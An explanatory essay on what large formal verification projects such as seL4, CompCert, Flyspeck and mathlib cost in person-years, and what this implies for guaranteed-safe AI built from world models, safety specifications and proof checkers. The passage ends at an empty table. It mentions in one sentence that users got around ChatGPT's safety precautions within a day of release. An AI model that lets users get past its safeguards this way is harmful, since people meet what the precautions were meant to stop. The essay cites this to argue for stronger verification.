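# What large formal verification projects cost, and what that implies for guaranteed-safe AI

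## What would have to be built, and why measure it in person-years?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system carries a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the chance that its actions cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family, and its argument starts from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet, while a proof can cover every situation a mathematical model allows. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea.

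Nobody has built the kind of mathematical model these proposals need at close to full scale, so nobody knows what one would cost. People estimate the cost from finished projects that also needed long machine-checked proofs: seL4, the core of an operating system; CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language; Flyspeck, a proof about the densest way to stack spheres; and mathlib, a library of checked mathematics.

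### The three components

An AI controller for a power grid might decide from minute to minute which batteries charge and which power stations run. The grid's operator would want to know that the chance of the controller causing a blackout in a given year is below 1 in 10,000. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) discusses this application and uses the precedent of nuclear power, where standards often require the chance of dangerous failure to be about that low. The *ARIA SAGEflex* project is already working on safeguarded AI agents for flexible supply and demand at the edges of the grid.

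The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid, it would contain equations for how power flows through the lines, how the grid's frequency drifts when supply and demand diverge, and how transformers fail. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the model cover every future effect that bears on safety, so it can leave out most of the world. For things that are hard to predict, such as human behaviour, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities. The grid model might then give a range for demand in each minute, and the proof would have to hold for every path demand could take within that range. A wider range is more likely to include the actual demand, but it makes the proof harder.

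The second component is a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the terms of the world model. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of ARIA's programme thesis, gives a sample. Adapted to the grid, it reads:

P(blackout with the AI controller, and no blackout if the controller does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The formula compares two runs of the model under the same weather and equipment faults, one in which the controller acts and one in which it "does nothing". A blackout counts against the controller only if it happens in the first run and not in the second. Because a grid that nobody balances soon fails, "does nothing" would have to mean that today's operators and automatic systems stay in charge.

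The last component is the verifier, which checks that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 8 is still testing, but with a known limit on how much is left uncovered, and formal proof begins at level 9. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore includes methods other than formal proof, and comparisons with seL4 or CompCert apply to its strictest methods.

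In the grid case, the controller would go into service only after a separate program had checked its proof. Operators would then monitor whether the real grid still behaved like the model, because the guarantee holds only while it does.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal verification means proving by machine-checked logic that a system meets a precise specification. Sorting a list of numbers makes a small example. *Week 9*, a chapter of an online programming course, specifies a correct sorting program in two lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check:

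```
List.Sorted (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) ∧
sort xs ~ xs
```

The first line requires the output to be in ascending order, and the second requires it to be a rearrangement of the input. Both must hold for every list `xs`, and there are infinitely many lists, so testing can't prove that they always hold. The specification needs both lines because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second. Grid specifications can be incomplete in the same way. If a specification only prohibits overloading power lines, a controller that disconnects every customer satisfies it.

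Lean is a proof assistant, as are Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq). A person or an AI writes a proof script, which guides the software through the argument, and the software checks every step. For sorting, the argument is by induction. An empty list is already sorted. If the tail of a list is sorted, and inserting a number into a sorted list leaves it sorted, then the whole list comes out sorted. Writing this argument in Lean takes much longer than explaining it to a person. The program in *Week 9* has 6 lines and its proof script has 60, 10 of which repeat an earlier lemma. The ratio of proof lines to program lines, which engineers call the proof-to-code ratio, is about ten to one here.

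A computer can easily check those 60 lines, but finding them is hard, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain why in *Provably safe systems*. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. If the alphabet had only two symbols and the shortest proof were 100 symbols long, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or roughly 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, but checking any one candidate would only require reading its 100 symbols. The checker for Metamath, another proof system, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

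In practice, people shorten the search by finding intermediate statements. If one splits the proof into two halves of 50 symbols each, the search shrinks to 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ candidates, which the same computer can check in 26 days. In the sorting proof, that statement is the lemma about inserting one number into a sorted list. Much of the skill in writing proof scripts lies in finding such statements, and until recently that required specialists.

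Checking a proof is easier than finding one, which matters for safety as well as for cost. People can inspect a checker that is only a few hundred lines long, so an untrusted AI system can do the search, because the checker will reject a wrong proof. This already works for hard mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a formal proof in Lean of a result about fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to prove for some 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported that the agents searched for 88 hours. To rely on the result, a reader has to understand the statement of the theorem and trust Lean, but doesn't need to know how the agents found the proof.

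### Counting in person-years

A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, so it measures effort rather than calendar time. Ten people who work for two years put in 20 person-years, and so do four people who work for five. How long a job takes depends on how many people can usefully work on it at once and on which parts can't be finished until others are. Nobody can finish the proof about the grid controller, for instance, while engineers are still changing the grid model.

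AI greatly widens the gap between total working time and calendar time. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of one agent running day and night, in less than four calendar days. An agent-year is also not the same as a person-year, so the usual approach is to estimate how long people would have needed for the same result. *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of ARIA's programme thesis (Ammann, May 2026), does this for a 16,000-line software toolkit that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt on its own. The estimate for human engineers is 2 to 17 weeks. That range is wide even though the program already existed and anyone could inspect it, so estimates for things nobody has built should be treated as at least as uncertain.

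Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI themselves compare it with verified software. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, published by Kolly and Segerie in April 2023, describes Dalrymple's early plan and includes an annex that Dalrymple largely wrote. The annex lists scaling up the process that produced Everest (verified software for secure web connections), seL4 and CompCert among the first research projects, and calls this "a natural intermediary step". Later that year Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work of making provably safe software into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two really hard. They cited seL4, the product of "gargantuan effort", as evidence that people can do them at all, and concluded that AI would have to build such systems "rapidly and at scale".

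Neither passage gives a number for the effort. To get one, an estimator has to look up how much effort seL4 or CompCert took per line, guess how many lines a world model needs, and multiply. The result is in person-years because the verification teams recorded their work that way. Ammann accepts the premise behind such estimates, writing that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size", but expects AI tools to change this. Dalrymple has also compared the work to the Large Hadron Collider. According to Kolly and Segerie, he expected a sufficient model of the world to be among humanity's most significant science projects but to cost less than the collider.

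The software comparison has since come to fit ARIA's own programme better. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that his leading candidate for a first demonstration is now a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. Ammann's thesis also starts with cybersecurity and leaves energy grids for later. A firewall is software, like seL4, but the comparison needs more care for an energy grid, which also involves weather and customers.

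### Three costs that one number can blur

A figure in person-years can refer to the work of proving, specifying or modelling, and reducing the work needed for one need not reduce it for the others. Dalrymple's first sketch of the plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (written under the name davidad), has a separate hypothesis for each. He has since called the sketch largely outdated, but the distinction still applies.

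His "Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis" concerns whether anyone can prove that a controller keeps blackouts within a set bound in a model of the grid. Ammann concedes that an ordinary written-out proof may be out of reach if the controller is a neural network, so her programme aims to use certificates instead. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that falls whenever the system moves, so that the system must settle down. An AI can learn a candidate function by training, and a checker can then confirm, with far less work, that it has the required property. The proof-to-code ratio tracks the work of producing proofs, which is also where an AI that searches faster helps most directly.

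The "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" is the claim that people can write down a set of conditions whose fulfilment makes catastrophe very unlikely. Dalrymple hopes these conditions can be crude. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that one can protect a listener's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. The grid has some crude conditions, such as a minimum voltage. "Blackout" is harder to define, because someone has to decide whether one dark street counts, and whether it counts when the controller cuts off a district on purpose to save the rest of the country. No proof assistant can settle these questions. *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter that verifies the same kind of program in Coq, makes the general point that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want humans to remain responsible for the specification,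 with AI to help.

The effort of specifying and the effort of proving also affect each other. The same chapter defines "sorted" in two equivalent ways, one comparing each number with its neighbour and the other comparing every pair of positions in the list. The correctness proof is easy with the first definition but long and complicated with the second, although the program and the meaning of the specification are the same. A team that spends an extra month on its definitions may save much more than a month on its proofs, but a project's total in person-years will not show that saving.

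The guarantee also depends on whether the model is true, a question Dalrymple called the "Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis". Suppose the grid model treats transformer faults and solar output as independent, and then a heatwave overheats a transformer just as cloud cuts the solar supply. The power fails even though the proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers testing, but it doesn't reduce the work of getting the assumptions right.

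The guarantee also depends on how likely the model is to be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, and a proof shows that the controller is safe in the model for n steps, then the controller is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is one in a million, then over a year, or 8,760 steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.991. Even with a flawless proof that the controller never causes a blackout in the model, the chance that it causes one in the real grid could be nearly 0.9% a year, almost 90 times the 1 in 10,000 that the operator asked for. To meet the target, ε would have to fall to about one in 88 million, or one wrong hour in 10,000 years. Engineers would have to justify that figure from measurements and knowledge of the grid, which a faster search for proofs does not supply.

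## What did the verified software projects cost?

Published figures for seL4 range from 8 to 25 person-years of effort and from $127 to $700 per line of code. They all come from members of the team that did the work, and most are consistent after accounting for what each includes.

### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so any bug in it can do unlimited damage. seL4 is a microkernel, which means the kernel is kept to a minimum and everything else, including device drivers and file systems, runs as ordinary programs. It divides up memory, switches between programs, passes messages and controls access. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, designed seL4 and proved it correct between April 2005 and July 2009. It then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a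 page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the kernel's startup code, and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof script.

The team proved functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what the kernel's specification allows. They described the kernel in three layers, which their article *seL4* illustrates with the scheduler, the part that decides what runs next. The abstract specification only requires the scheduler to pick any program that is ready to run, or to idle. The executable specification requires it to search through queues ordered by priority. The C code implements that search with pointers and arrays.

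The kernel's designers wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and software translated it into Isabelle to produce the executable specification. The designers then rewrote the prototype in C for speed. The proof doesn't rely on either translation being correct, because it concerns the C code itself.

Two proofs connect the three layers. The design proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and the code proof shows that the C does only what the executable specification allows. Both work by matching steps. For example, the abstract specification uses a tree to record who gave whom access to memory, while the layer below uses a linked list, so the team first defined when a list represents a tree. They then proved for every kernel operation that if the two layers start in matching states and the lower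 one takes a step, the upper one can take a step that makes them match again. The layers therefore match after any number of steps, so most facts about the abstract specification also hold for the C code.

Steps match only while the kernel's data is consistent, so the team also needed invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. In a list whose items point both forwards and backwards, one invariant is that each backward pointer leads to the previous item. Any function that writes to memory might corrupt the list, so the team had to prove each invariant for the whole kernel, not just for the functions that edit the list. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the costs, and reports that invariants took 80% of the work on the design proof.

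If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes, never reads past the end of an array and never gets stuck in an endless loop. In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code, start-up code and cache management were all correct.

### Which person-years each figure counts

Klein and colleagues divide the effort up to 2009 as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype | 2 |
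| C code | 0.2 |
| Frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Design proof | 8 |
| Code proof | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The often-quoted figure of 25 person-years is a looser count of the same project. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that it includes exploratory work and models the team later dropped, which probably accounts for most of the difference. On the project's mailing list, a team member who signed as Toby (2015) described 25 as the raw number people quoted around 2012 and recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source.

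Klein also gives "about twelve" person-years for verifying the kernel itself, which fits the table, where the two proofs and the specifications add up to 11.5. Papers that give 11 leave out the specifications. "About 20" covers all the proof work, including the nine person-years on tools, but not the kernel's design and coding. The table gives 2.2 person-years for design and coding, while *seL4* gives 30 person-months, or 2.5 person-years, because it includes the four months spent on the abstract specification.

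The figures of 8 and "under 10" are predictions. The team thought it could build and verify a similar kernel with two person-years of development and six of proof. Reusing the tools would eliminate nine person-years of work but leave 11.5 of proof and specification, so the prediction also assumes that an experienced team would do that part with about half the effort. That is plausible, but the team didn't test it by verifying a second kernel from scratch.

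For estimating the cost of a world model, the choice between 12 and 20 person-years depends on whether suitable tools already exist. Part of the nine person-years went on a precise mathematical model of the C language and of computer memory, which is the nearest thing in seL4 to a world model. The half a person-year recorded for specifications is an underestimate, because the eight person-years for the design proof include much of the work of getting the specifications right. That proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier.

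The 22.7 person-years average out to about five people working full-time for just over four years. Klein's *Correct OS kernel?* reports that most of the verification engineers had no PhD and many had never used a proof assistant before. They learned on the job, alongside experts on the team.

### What a line of verified code cost

The prices per line are harder to reconcile than the person-years. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein gives $700 a line for the full 25 person-years and under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel. Klein and colleagues later gave $362 a line for all 22.7 person-years. That is close to the earlier kernel price but covers almost twice as much work, because the cost per person-year is lower. For 8,700 lines, the earlier prices imply about $250,000 per person-year and the later one about $140,000.

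The $362 a line in the 2014 paper includes design, code, tools and proof, but other accounts describe it differently. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by NICTA and the defence company General Dynamics, presents it as the cost of the correctness proof alone. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, gives "less than $400" a line, excluding one-off spending on tools. The figure for a repeat also varies, from $127 a line in Klein and colleagues to about $200 in Potts and colleagues and $230 in Klein. Because the dollar figures are inconsistent, person-years are the safer unit.

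The team's favourite comparison is with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. The industry's rule of thumb for its second-highest level is $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size. Klein deliberately overestimated the project's cost at $6 million, which is still about 30% less. *Correct OS kernel?* had claimed that the proof was cheaper by an order of magnitude, because Klein used $10,000 a line and got $87 million. Klein and colleagues later corrected the $10,000 and called it "an embarrassing typo". The proof also gives more assurance than certification at that level, although Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since certification mostly addresses security and involves more than verification.

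seL4 took 22.7 person-years, roughly four to six times the effort of developing a similar kernel without a proof. A standard cost model estimates 4 person-years for an unverified kernel of this size, and a German team spent about 6 on a similar kernel called Pistachio. Klein and colleagues conclude that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software, but they base that ratio on the 8 person-years predicted for a repeat of the project.

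### The cost of further proofs and of changes

Between 2009 and 2014, the team spent about 8.5 more person-years on further proofs, bringing the total to about 31.

| Later work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Proof for a faster way of passing messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled machine code matches the C | 2 |
| Specification and proof for setting up systems on seL4 | 2 |

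The proof about the machine code meant that the compiler no longer had to be trusted. The earlier work also made the security proofs easier. One of them proved integrity, meaning that a program can't alter data it has no permission to alter. The team only had to prove this about the abstract specification, because the correctness proof extended the result to the C code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team thought a direct proof about the C code would have needed.

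Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months because the abstract specification was too permissive. If a specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready, the choice can depend on one program's secret, and another program could infer that secret from the schedule. The team spent 18.5 of those person-months removing such free choices from the specification and repairing the correctness proof to match. Writing a loose specification to make the first proof easier may mean more work later, when a stronger property is needed.

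Changing the kernel also meant changing the proof, and the effort depended on what the change affected. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to build and under a week to verify. Adding interrupts and separate address spaces took several months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. A feature for faster replies between programs touched less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

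### CompCert

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute Inria, wrote the CompCert compiler to rule this out. Its main theorem is that whenever CompCert successfully compiles a C program, the machine code behaves as the C program prescribes. To state the theorem precisely, Leroy had to define mathematically what C and machine-code programs do.

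CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each from one intermediate language to the next. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, and together these proofs give the main theorem. Leroy sometimes proved a checker correct instead of the algorithm in a pass. For example, in the pass that decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, an unverified program proposes an assignment and a small verified checker tests it. CompCert stops if the test fails. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want to divide the work between an AI system and its verifier in the same way.

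In 2009 CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about 3 person-years. Of those lines, 14% defined the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the languages and 76% were proof. That is about five lines of proof per line of compiler code, compared with 23 lines of Isabelle per line of C in seL4. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy 2011) gave 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. For later versions people often quote about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. The later figures include the earlier work.

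Unlike the seL4 team, Leroy didn't publish a breakdown of person-years by task, so it's unclear how much of the 3 person-years went into defining the languages. In 2009 the parser, assembler and linker were still unverified. CompCert has since become a product, and *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the first commercially available optimizing compiler to be formally verified. The project's website now lists support for almost all of the 2011 version of C and for four processor families.

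Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, suggest two reasons why the seL4 microkernel needed so much more effort than a verified compiler. A compiler's correctness can be stated in one sentence, since the output must behave like the input, while a microkernel needs a long description of what it should do. A compiler also splits naturally into passes that people can verify separately, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

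The choice of programming language also affected the proof effort. Leroy wrote CompCert in the proof assistant's own language, so he could reason about it directly. The seL4 team needed the speed of C, so they had to model C and add another layer of proof. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* estimates that stopping at the Haskell prototype would have saved about a third of the proof effort. But users would then have had to trust a Haskell compiler ten times the size of seL4. CompCert's users similarly have to trust an unverified compiler, which turns Leroy's Rocq code into an executable program.

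### How other verified systems compare

Fisher and colleagues gathered size and effort figures from the papers on eight verified systems. The table lists three of the smaller systems beside the 2009 figures for seL4 and CompCert.

| System | What it is | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Microkernel | 8,700 | 200,000 | 22.7 |
| CompCert | C compiler | 42,000 with proof | | 3 |
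| CertiKOS | Hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| FSCQ | File system | 24,000 with proof | | under 5 |
| RockSalt | Checker for untrusted code in a browser | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |

For seL4, Fisher and colleagues list 13 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof. But the 13 person-years cover only the design, the code and the two original proofs, not the tools, while the 480,000 lines include years of later work. Dividing the lines by the person-years gives 37,000 lines of proof per person-year. The rate for the 2009 proof, counting the work on its tools, is just under 10,000.

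The amount of code verified per person-year varied widely. The CertiKOS team verified about 2,000 lines, the seL4 team fewer than 400, and the RockSalt team possibly as few as 50. Counting code and proof together, all five teams produced between about 5,000 and 20,000 lines per person-year, if the two upper limits are close to the true effort. Effort seems to follow the length of the proof much more closely than the length of the program. Unfortunately, estimators don't know a proof's length until someone has written it. Fisher and colleagues point out that, apart from seL4 and CompCert, the systems they list are research prototypes, and a product might well have taken more effort.

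### What the money bought

The proof of seL4's C code uncovered 144 bugs that earlier use and a bug-finding tool had missed. Before the code proof began in earnest, students had used seL4 for more than six months and programmers had moved it to another type of processor. Together with the tool, this had turned up 16 bugs. Most of the 144 were typos or misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

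The larger benefit is that a small verified program can protect a large unverified system. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy and must never let information pass between them. The device runs copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of code. seL4's 10,000 verified lines keep the components apart, so the only other running component that has to be trustworthy is a program of about 2,000 lines. Klein's team had not yet finished the proof for the whole device.

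DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this idea in its High-Assurance Cyber-Military Systems programme (HACMS). Fisher and colleagues recount that the programme began by giving professional hackers, the Red Team, six weeks with the source code and documents of several vehicles. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

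HACMS researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, and after 16 months they had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The Red Team got another six weeks and couldn't break in. This version didn't yet run seL4. The researchers had written much of the software in a new language that rules out memory errors, and had proved a few properties of the whole system, such as that the quadcopter discards any unauthenticated message. These guarantees were weaker than full functional correctness and took much less work, but they gave the programme a great deal of security. At seL4's rate, proving full functional correctness for 80,000 lines would have taken about 190 person-years, even if effort rose only in proportion to size.

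seL4 came in during the next phase, on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. It divided one of the onboard computers into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including communication with the ground, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera application. This time the Red Team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. After six weeks they had not managed to get out of it or to disturb the flight of either vehicle. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. They destroyed the camera application, and the quadcopter flew on.

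That is good evidence that the separation works in a real vehicle, with real hardware and drivers that the proof doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence that the proof was worth its cost, because the researchers had redesigned the whole system around the two partitions, and Fisher and colleagues describe no trial in which an unverified kernel did the same job. The tests also excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct.

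In the last phase, which came closer to guaranteed-safe AI, the researchers gave the helicopter a verified monitor that overrides all other software if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. seL4 protects the monitor from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave its zone. The monitor needs no information about the other software's goals, but it does need an accurate position reading, which a proof about the software can't guarantee.

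## What did formalizing mathematics cost before AI did much of it?

A model of a power grid would contain a lot of mathematics, so people who estimate the work of building one also look at formalization, writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a language that a proof assistant can check. Their usual examples are Flyspeck, which produced a formal proof of one theorem, and mathlib, a library that hundreds of people are still extending. Flyspeck took about 20 person-years, although nobody seems to have measured the time. Mathlib's statistics cover lines and theorems rather than hours, but under rough assumptions the work came to 50 to 200 person-years by late 2025.

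### Why Hales wanted a formal proof

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that the way grocers stack oranges packs balls as tightly as possible. This stacking fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The mathematicians Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's claim, known as the Kepler conjecture, in August 1998. The proof combined a long text with many computer calculations, and a journal asked twelve referees to check it.

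Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that referees reviewed his proof of the conjecture for years, until they were exhausted and quit. They never completely certified it, and the full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission. Frustrated, Hales started Flyspeck to bypass the referees by formalizing the proof. He announced the project in January 2003 and expected it to take about 20 person-years.

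### What the team had to formalize

The proof rules out every possible counterexample. It splits space into cells, which reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours. It then represents the arrangement of those neighbours as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. A computer lists every graph that a counterexample could have and eliminates each one in turn. The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), divides the work into four parts.

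| Part | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the proof | about 300 pages | 5 hours |
| List of possible graphs | 18,762 graphs | a few hours |
| Linear programs, which eliminate the graphs | 43,078 programs | 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities, which supply geometric bounds | over 23,000 inequalities | 5,000 processor-hours |

A linear program here is a set of simple constraints that a counterexample would have to satisfy. One small example in the account requires that x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 6 and x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15. If x is at least 5, then y is at most 1, so the last constraint limits x to 4.57, which is a contradiction. For larger sets of constraints, ordinary software looks for numbers to multiply the constraints by so that they add up to an impossible inequality, such as 0 ≤ −0.3. The proof assistant HOL Light then only has to redo the arithmetic, so the software that finds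 the multipliers can be unverified, like the program that proposes storage slots in CompCert.

The nonlinear inequalities were harder because each must hold at infinitely many points. To prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2, a computer can work with whole ranges instead of single numbers. For these values of x, arctan x lies between about 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22. That range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the inequality. It is too wide because the method doesn't account for x and arctan x rising together. Using the slope and curvature narrows it to between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the inequality. When the result is still too wide, the program splits the x values into smaller ranges and tries again on each.

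Flyspeck's main cost was clearly people's time, though checking its inequalities also took a lot of computing. The inequalities have up to six variables, and HOL Light carries out every multiplication as a series of logical steps, which is far slower than a processor's own arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev, who wrote most of this part, had to optimize it heavily before a large cloud computation could finish it. In the summer of 2014 it ran on Microsoft's cloud for about 5,000 processor-hours, or less than a week on 32 cores. Radboud University repeated the calculation that October in 9,370 processor-hours and got identical results.

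The Flyspeck team announced the project's completion on 10 August 2014, eleven and a half years after Hales launched it. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had proved in Isabelle that the list of graphs is complete, while the rest of the proof is in HOL Light. The team translated the statement of Bauer and Nipkow's theorem by hand into HOL Light, which takes it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

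### Did it take 20 person-years?

Looking back, Hales estimates the effort at 20 work years, the same as the forecast. He cites no time records, so the match is weak evidence that the forecast was right. Flyspeck has no breakdown by task like seL4's, so it's unclear what the 20 years include.

A full count may well be higher. The official account of the project has 22 authors and lists five PhD theses directly related to it. If each thesis involved two years of formalization, the theses alone would account for half of the 20 person-years. Some work also went into approaches that the team later replaced. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), the project was then using Coq for the nonlinear inequalities and Isabelle for the linear programs. The team eventually did both in HOL Light.

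Hales also spent much of the project changing the mathematics. As he made the original proof precise enough to formalize, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a simpler way of dividing up space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. Each week Hales asked whether revising the proof or formalizing it would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he always decided on revising. A project that starts from a polished textbook would avoid much of this work, but one that has to invent its model as it goes probably wouldn't.

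Old computer code also caused trouble. The definition of a planar graph came from an algorithm that Hales had written around 1993 without formalization in mind. The program had been translated from Java to ML, then to Isabelle, then to HOL Light, and Hales describes verifying the final version as very unpleasant. During the formalization, the team corrected hundreds of small errors in the text and one significant error in its most technically difficult part.

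Other large proofs took less calendar time. Georges Gonthier's team finished a formal proof of the odd order theorem in 2012, after six years. Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and the theorem is that any finite group with an odd number of elements can be built up from commutative ones. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) puts the proof at roughly 150,000 lines. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved in a new area between algebra and topology. A group led by Johan Commelin completed this check, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022, after about 19 months. Commelin's group was probably faster partly because it could build on mathlib, while Gonthier's had to write much of its algebra library along the way, but the theorems and teams were too different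 for a fair comparison.

### Wiedijk's estimate for a whole curriculum

In the early 2000s Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Nijmegen, tried to estimate the cost of formalizing all the mathematics that working mathematicians take for granted. He needed to know how many times longer a text becomes when it is formalized. Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed Automath, an early language for checking proofs, had noticed that this ratio, now called the de Bruijn factor, stays roughly constant within a book.

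Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* compares the file sizes of three mathematical texts before and after formalization. Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic takes up 189 kilobytes as ordinary text and 736 kilobytes in Automath, a factor of 3.9. For two shorter texts that others had formalized in the proof assistant Mizar, the factors were 4.6 and 6.7. Long names and blank spaces can inflate a file, so Wiedijk also compared compressed versions and got 3.7, 3.1 and 4.1. He settled on a factor of about four.

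Wiedijk's *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* then multiplies five numbers:

12 subjects × 400 pages × 3 kilobytes per page × 4 × 2.5 person-years per megabyte ≈ 140 person-years

The 12 subjects are those that all six Dutch universities with mathematics degrees taught to undergraduates. The 400 pages are a guess at the length of a thorough textbook. Together, the first four numbers give about 56 megabytes of formal text. The rate of 2.5 person-years per megabyte is a compromise between the rates of two earlier efforts. A project in Nijmegen had needed about 3 person-years for one megabyte, and Mizar's contributors needed about 2, including later revisions. The estimate leaves out developing the proof assistant.

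Because the method multiplies its inputs, an error in any of them changes the total proportionally. With a de Bruijn factor of 6.7 instead of 4, the estimate is 235 person-years. Some pages also take far more work than the average. A textbook may give only a few lines to the Jordan curve theorem, which shows that a closed loop that never crosses itself has an inside and an outside, but Wiedijk reports that Mizar's contributors had already put about 4 person-years into formalizing it and still hadn't finished.

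Flyspeck took more work per page than Wiedijk's figures imply. His figures work out to about 34 textbook pages per person-year, but Flyspeck's 300 pages took 20 person-years, or 15 pages per person-year. Its scripts also run to half a million lines, or more than 1,600 for each printed page, which is far more than four times the length of the text. This is partly because the team had to formalize the calculations and a lot of geometry that the printed proof assumes.

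Wiedijk thought his estimate should discourage small groups from trying to build such a library alone. In a later essay, which Buzzard (2020) quoted on the Lean users' chat, he still estimated that formalizing undergraduate mathematics would take more than a hundred person-years. He added that nobody had yet worked out how to keep a library well organized when many people contribute to it.

### How mathlib grew

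Mathlib is the most successful attempt so far to solve that problem. Lean users started it in the summer of 2017 as a single shared library for all of mathematics. The 2020 and 2021 figures below come from the Lean community's *2021* review. The October 2025 milestone is from *2 million* (van Doorn, 2025), and the July 2026 figures are from mathlib's statistics page, as cited in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (Yuan, 2026).

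| Date | Lines | Definitions | Theorems | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
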